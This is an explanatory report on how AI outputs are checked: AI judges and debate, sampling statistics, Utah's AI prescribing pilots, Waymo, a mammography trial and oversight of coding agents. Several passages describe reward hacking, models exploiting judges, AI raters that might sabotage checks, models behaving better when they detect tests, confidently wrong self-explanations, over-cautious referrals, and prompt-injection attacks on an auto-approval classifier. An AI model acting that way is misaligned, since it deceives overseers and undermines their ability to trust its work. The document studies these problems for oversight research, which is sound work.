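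In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged only wrong answers to questions about medical images, both their own and one another's, without being told which model had written each one. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors. The simplest explanation may be that a model that misreads an image once is likely to misread it again. Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not remove the bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges also favoured models from their own family.

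### Critique and debate

An AI system can also help a person judge an answer by pointing out its flaws. Suppose an agent reports that annual aquarium passes would save a family $60. To check this, a parent would have to look up every price and repeat the calculation. If a second model flags that the agent guessed the youth price, the parent can confirm that by looking at a single page.

AI-written critiques have helped people find faults in summaries and computer code, but AI critics also report faults that don't exist. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, did better than individual people in 2024, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

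In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and criticize each other's, while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side should have the advantage. If so, developers could use the judge's decisions to train systems whose work people can't check directly.

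In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, and this helped weaker judges find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

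Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak model judge a strong model's answers to programming problems or logic puzzles. The critic said whether it agreed with each answer. For comparison, the judge saw only the strong model's defense of its answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as it did without the critic.

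In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily test beforehand whether its critic is better than its judge at recognising wrong answers.

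Debate has had some success with human judges too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a group that questioned a single adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

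This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for an important decision, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The final scores of the two groups are also close enough that chance could explain the difference. However, across the debate experiments, participants who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all participants. An organisation could send the less confident judgments to an expert.

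AI judges gained less from reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, and the results suggest that discussion among copies of the same model can spread errors. In seven-judge panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

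Debate can also fail by having little effect. In Jain and colleagues' test, showing people two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt them much, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as in any other version and ignored it. The AI rater also had no training in arguing both sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI systems settle their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

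Training systems through debate can also teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which this happened while the debaters became better at mathematics. In another, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted) than standard training on an AI rater's feedback.

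### Who checks the checker

An AI rater that checks a system needs checking itself, and if a second AI rater does that, the second one needs checking too. The usual answer is that a developer can end this series by comparing a sample of the AI rater's verdicts with ground truth. Jain and colleagues could measure how often their AI rater was wrong because trained fact-checkers had judged the same sentences. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to measure each judge's accuracy and the errors that judges share.

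The sample can also correct the AI rater's count of errors. If q is the share of outputs that it rejects, and e, c and f are the error, catch and false alarm rates as before, then q = ec + (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives

e = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose an AI rater rejects 12% of 100,000 outputs, and the sample shows that it catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs. Then about 9.3% of the outputs are wrong, and the rater has accepted nearly 1,900 of them, but the developer still doesn't know which ones.

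The answer key used to test an AI rater must not depend on that rater. If people consult the rater's verdicts while writing the key, they may copy its mistakes, and the test will make the rater look better than it is. Jain and colleagues expect good answer keys to become harder to obtain as AI systems overtake experts, and say there may already be none for some questions, such as those about morality.

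The developer also has to draw the sample at random from everything the AI rater judges, including the outputs it accepts with high confidence. If reviewers check only what it rejects, they will find its false alarms but none of the errors it missed. In Jain and colleagues' data, a random 300 of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences would contain about 23 errors. From that sample, the developer would estimate an error rate between about 5% and 11%, which may be precise enough for a chatbot but not for prescriptions.

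As with human reviewers, a catch rate measured on one system may not hold for another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that an AI rater overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It underestimates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their right answers as wrong when its own answer would have been wrong. The paper therefore recommends testing each pairing of model and rater against ground truth. A developer should also measure the catch rate again on a new sample after training a system on the AI rater's verdicts, because the system may have learned which errors the rater misses.

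The sample could also mislead if an AI rater behaved well only when it recognised a test. Jain and colleagues suggest that future AI raters might sabotage the checking. To guard against this, the developer would have to make the sampled cases indistinguishable from ordinary work.

Even when all these conditions hold, the AI rater may save less human work than a developer hopes. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, combining its verdicts with ground truth can at best halve the ground truth needed. A developer that would otherwise have people check 1,000 outputs would still need them to check at least 500. Companies will often face this limit when they test their best model, because they have no better model to judge it.

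## When a good record justifies less checking

Few people check the sums on a pocket calculator. Most couldn't explain how it works, but they trust its next answer because calculators are almost always right. A company that wants to stop reviewing an AI system's outputs makes the same argument when it says that the system has done well so far and that reviewing everything takes time and money.

### Trusting the process

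A theory of knowledge called reliabilism supports this argument. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1979, held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that a bus is coming without knowing how eyes work.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to follow. They argued that scientists can still trust the results if they have good grounds for thinking the process is reliable. Programmers may have tested that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The results may stay much the same when modellers vary their assumptions. Experts may have sound reasons for the way they built the model, and the methods may have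 a history of success. A track record is only part of this evidence, so a company that offers nothing else has a weaker case.

One objection to reliabilism is that a process can be reliable without anyone knowing it. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the US president is in New York. The man has no evidence for the belief or for his power, and BonJour thought the belief was unjustified even though it was true. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by asking for evidence of reliability. But someone has to gather that evidence, usually by comparing many results with ground truth, so most of the checking still happens, but earlier.

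Another objection, which philosophers call the generality problem, is harder to answer. Suppose an AI system renews a blood thinner for an 80-year-old with weak kidneys. This is an AI renewal, a blood thinner renewal and a renewal for a patient with kidney disease. The system might be right in 99.9% of all its renewals but only 90% of those for patients with kidney disease, and reliabilism doesn't specify which figure counts. The patient's doctor would want the figure for the narrowest group in which the error rate might differ, but narrower groups contain fewer past cases.

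### Doctronic's first months

Utah's agreement with Doctronic applies the argument from reliability through a timetable in which doctors review fewer prescriptions as the record grows. Published accounts of the timetable differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same number, followed immediately by a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in the second phase.

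The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Its terms are stricter than the sampling reports suggest, but its figure of 250 patients is a total, not one for each class.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
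| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has made it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In April 2026, the state refused the Utah Medical Licensing Board's request to suspend the programme. Its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), also describes phase two as clinician review soon after the system issues the prescription. The state said Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no required score.

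Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Reports on Utah's newer pilots in November 2026 mention no move to phase two.

The state has published results from the first five months. Per 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals and referred the other 280 to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with about 655 of the 720 (91%). For the other 65, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 that neither accepted. Physicians thought the system was right to refer 69% of the 280 cases and overly cautious in referring the other 31%.

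The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If the second physician had also read the 91% that the first accepted, and questioned 5% of them, the share accepted by both would have been about 86%.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, a physician who read only its notes might agree with a dangerous renewal. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* also announced a partnership with third-party evaluators in October.

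About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between the system and its clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

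The absence of serious incidents shows little about how the system would perform without review, because a physician had approved every renewal before the patient received it. The cases where physicians disagreed with the system are better evidence, since they show what it would have done on its own.

Doctronic also had a record from before the launch. In a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. Both founders co-wrote the study. The generality problem applies here too, because deciding what to do about a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

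### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that goes further by letting an AI system issue first-time prescriptions. Adults with mild to moderate acne photograph their faces with an app from Nolla Health and answer questions about their medical history. The system scores the acne and can choose among eight creams and gels. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, considers these drugs low-risk because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

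Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the terms. At first, two physicians review each prescription before it goes out. Then the system sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacist, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the last phase, they review a sample of at least 10%. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the system and the reviewing physicians. The system must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a physician has to take over.

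According to HealthDay, the first phase covers 100 patients and the second another 400, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, put the second number at about 500 in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The later samples are monthly. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. This time the company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

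Fadul said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, far more than the pilot's first phases will provide. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of internal test cases. Both figures come from the company, and tests on prepared cases may leave out problems that appear with real patients, such as poor photographs or careless answers to the questions.

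Utah approved two more healthcare pilots at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans. Both companies need written approval before they can reduce human oversight.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes serious errors at a rate p, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without an error, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n.

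| Cases without a serious error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first phase) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two phases) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These limits assume that the reviewers would notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the limit after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to 5%. An error rate of a few per cent may be tolerable for acne cream if most errors cause only redness, but even 0.24% for blood thinners could mean 24 dangerous renewals among 10,000 patients.

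Nolla's 95% threshold is also imprecise, because agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%. A system that truly agreed with physicians 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing, while one that agreed exactly 95% of the time would have about a 38% chance of failing. A good system might also miss the threshold because its reviewers were inconsistent. In Doctronic's data, the second physician usually thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information.

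The rule about hard stops covers the more serious errors, but it tests the system only on patients who should trigger a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients shouldn't receive the drug and the system stops all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is rough for small numbers, gives 30%.) Nolla could learn much more by adding test cases with patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, since both conditions rule out treatment through the app.

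In the final phase, the small sample becomes the main problem. If the system makes five serious errors in a month and physicians read a random 10% of its prescriptions, the chance that the sample contains none of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a 5% sample, the minimum for Doctronic, it is 77%. If the physicians catch only 60% of the errors they read, the chance that they miss all five with a 10% sample rises to 73%.

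A fault that keeps producing errors will eventually show up in the sample. If it causes five errors a month, the chance that a 10% sample misses all of them falls to 21% after three months. Sampling is therefore fairly good at detecting persistent faults in the system, but it does little to protect individual patients. Physicians could improve it without doing more work by reading every renewal of a blood thinner and very few renewals of eye drops.

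### When a check pays

An organisation that knows roughly how often its system errs can work out whether reviewing every output is worthwhile. As before, e, c and f are the error, catch and false alarm rates. Let L be the average loss that catching an error prevents, K the cost of one check and R the cost of wrongly rejecting a correct output. Then a check pays when

e × c × L > K + (1 − e) × f × R

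The left side is the harm that the average check prevents. The right side is the combined cost of the reviewer's time and false alarms.

Suppose a check costs $3, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs, and each wrong rejection costs $20 in delay and phone calls. Each check then costs about $3.40 on average, including wrong rejections. If 1% of outputs are wrong, checking is worth the money when the average error costs more than about $570. If the system improves and only 0.5% are wrong, that threshold rises to about $1,130. If the reviewer also gets bored and catches only 20% of errors, it rises to about $3,400.

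A good record can therefore justify less checking even though some errors remain. This is the most defensible form of the founders' argument. But L is an average, and rare, very costly errors can account for most of it. Suppose that one error in 100 causes $100,000 of harm and the others cost $50 each. The average is then about $1,050, so checking pays at an error rate of 1% but not quite at 0.5%. If two errors in 100 are that serious, the average is about $2,050 and checking pays at both rates. At an error rate of 0.5%, a pilot with 500 patients would contain two or three errors of any kind, too few to distinguish these two cases.

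L is also smaller for review after the action than for approval before it, because some of the harm may already have happened. The difference is small for acne cream, because the patient can stop using it. It is larger for a bleeding ulcer, which may need hospital treatment before a physician reads the case.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have a far longer record than either Utah pilot. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the miles the cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than estimated for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo's own comparison showed about 90% fewer serious-injury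 crashes.

Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the company must report crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check many of the counts. A crash is also better ground truth than a doctor's agreement, because it doesn't depend on whether a reviewer was paying attention.

Even this record is short for judging deaths, the rarest harm. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This is the 3/n rule again, with miles in place of prescriptions. Because injuries are more common, the evidence on them can be strong long before the evidence on deaths is.

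Waymo's cars get some human help. In a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, a car can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a route. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. One worker for about every 43 cars can't watch them all, so Waymo relies on each car to detect when it needs help, as Doctronic relies on its system to pass on difficult cases. The crash record reflects the cars and the remote workers together, so it doesn't show how safe the cars would be without the workers.

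### A trial that reduced the checking

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, tested the question more directly by reducing human checking and measuring the effect. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a group in which an AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI system's scores and its marks on suspicious areas.

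This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which women or their doctors discover between screenings. These include cancers the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

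Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this comparison in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial rules out an increase of more than 18%, which is below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance, but it doesn't prove that the AI arrangement reduced interval cancers.

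MASAI is the best evidence here that a hospital can safely reduce human checking, because it kept a comparison group, followed the women for two years and counted a harm that didn't depend on whether the radiologists agreed with the AI system. Utah's pilots have no such comparison group. MASAI also varied the amount of checking with the risk of each scan, whereas Utah's timetable reduces it for all patients once enough earlier patients have gone through the pilot.

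However, the result doesn't support removing radiologists, because every scan was read by at least one. The trial also can't separate the effect of sharing out the readings from the effect of showing radiologists the marks, so a hospital that did only the first might not get the same result.

### When the record stops applying

A record can stop being good evidence when the company changes the system. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after physicians judged 31% of its escalations overly cautious. The phase-one figures would then apply to an earlier, more careful version. The state office has said it isn't in a rush for this to happen. But the agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes in further training, and its phases count patients regardless of which version served them.

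TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford University that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it received at first. After an update, a company could run the new version on stored cases and return to full review for a time. Rerunning old cases takes little effort, but it can't show whether the new version asks patients different questions, because the stored answers come from conversations with the old version.

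New kinds of cases cause a similar problem even if the system stays the same. Doctronic hopes to add drugs that it left out for safety, such as injectable diabetes medicines, but a thousand good renewals of blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence that it can renew insulin safely. Fadul would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13, but a record of acne prescriptions for adults doesn't show what happens when a teenager misunderstands a question about pregnancy.

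The arithmetic above is also valid only if errors are independent, and software errors often aren't. An AI system that is wrong about a drug can harm every patient who takes it, whereas a doctor with the same mistaken belief can harm only their own patients. Suppose the system has handled 30,000 renewals without a serious error, but only 20 of them involved a particular pair of drugs. The error rate for patients who take that pair could still be as high as 14%.

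In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, in some cases after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. Because the cars share software, the fault spread across the fleet, but Waymo could also correct every car at once, which nobody can do with 3,000 human drivers.

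Sudden changes can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to help. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many driverless cars sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests arrived faster than the workers could answer, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Staffing based on months of ordinary days was too low for the surge.

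Finally, a system may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce their pollution only while the tests lasted. AI models can behave differently in tests without anyone programming them to. Developers and outside researchers have found that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they had recognised the test, and more when researchers suppressed that recognition. A good score in an artificial test is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, although models don't behave this way in every test and there is no evidence that Doctronic's or Nolla's systems do.

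Reviews of real work are harder for the system to detect, provided the company doesn't reveal them. If physicians choose their monthly sample at random after the system has issued the prescriptions, the system can't behave better only in the cases they will read. Doctronic and Nolla would also need to keep the current phase out of the system's instructions, so that it couldn't tell whether a physician had to approve its decision first.

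## How software agents are supervised now

Utah's prescription pilots reduce checking according to a timetable that the state and the companies agreed on in advance. Programmers who use AI agents mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch them. Much of the evidence on what they decide comes from the companies that sell the agents.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) described how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

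Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving actions in advance to supervising Claude as it works.

The data are stronger evidence of a move away from approving each step than of a move to live supervision. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so turning approvals off would by itself raise the interruption rate. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct Claude or give it missing context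 in about 3% of turns, but it is unknown how many of the other turns they watched.

Half of Claude's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch. But the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it asked at the right moments.

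The company also examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to make up 0.8% of the calls.

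Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data behind them. When the staff validated the method, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But some customers may review the work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. The figures also cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

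Anthropic can't link its customers' tool calls into whole sessions, so it's hard to tell from the 0.8% figure how many tasks include an irreversible action. If each task took 50 calls and irreversible actions were spread evenly across calls, about a third of tasks would include at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share could be much lower.

### An automatic check replaces the prompt

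Newer figures suggest that many users weren't reading the approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. (This isn't the same measure as February's, so the two don't form a trend.)

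On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It works much like the automatic mode in Claude in Chrome, with an AI classifier that blocks actions it flags as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to requiring the user's approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

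A 97% approval rate could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. To see how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements between the testers and auto mode, and the other figures are calculated from those.

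| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, and auto mode's was 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review every command it allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

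People may be more careful with their own files than with a vendor's test project. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. But the result fits the complaint that approval requests wear people out. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

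He worries more about prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, all failed against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Apollo Research, another outside company, designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Auto mode looks for dangerous actions but doesn't check whether the code is right. It also gives reviewers more work, because team and enterprise users who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague traditionally reads before the team merges it. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight in auto mode and return finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

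### What developers check and what they skip

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most of the developers were experienced programmers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

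The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test. Many drafted a plan with the agent and questioned it, and some wrote the hardest part of the code themselves as a guide. Afterwards they ran tests and looked through the changed files.

The developers rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the request and start again. Another estimated that the agent's explanations of its own reasons were wrong 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident then as when they were right.

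When reviewing finished work, developers often judged the plan instead of the code, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. They explained that agents write a lot of code, which takes longer to understand than code they wrote themselves. They also said that asking for one correction could mean reading everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

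How carefully developers checked an agent's work depended on the job. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code in a larger system because colleagues needed to know exactly how it worked. Several trusted the agent most with work they knew little about. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge code in that language.

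Reviewing the plan is probably the best of these shortcuts, since Anthropic's figures suggest that people do think about plans. But the interviewed developers said that agents sometimes ignore instructions and go off on tangents, so a good plan doesn't guarantee good code. Passing tests doesn't guarantee it either. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed.

The study's sample of 17 people is too small to show how common each habit is, and people may describe their work as more careful than it is. The interviews are more than a year old. Watching live might matter more now that agents work for hours, but it would take more of the developer's time.

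### More code than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

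At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise had causes other than AI. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.46. Reviewers still had to handle the whole increase. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

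| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, the number that no colleague had reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

Despite this, the team still merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse, though someone who wants fewer human checks could conclude that much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary.

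A high merge rate is weak evidence of code quality because lenient reviewers would also produce one. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the review, but a revert requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. A security weakness may go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. Faults are also more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people read the code.

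Even if the revert rate stays steady, more output can mean more harm. If 2% of changes are bad enough to undo, tripling the number of changes triples the number of bad ones. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while pull requests rose 1.8 times on the same estimate. Developers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones, and the records don't show which. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project, which is mildly reassuring.

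To find out whether changes merged without human review have more serious faults, the company could have experienced engineers check a random sample of reviewed and unreviewed changes, without telling them which were which. If both groups had equally few serious faults, the case for less human review would be much stronger.

Public projects show a similar decline in review among the people who rely most on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects by 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people who ran many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout.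 Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so agents explain only part of the difference.

Other studies disagree about how closely people review AI code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although teams merged the agents' work faster. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Reviewers at the company they studied had too much code of every kind to review, but they don't seem to have been easier on AI code.

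A company short of reviewers can also release less code than it writes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates the combined effect of successive AI coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers record as they work, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

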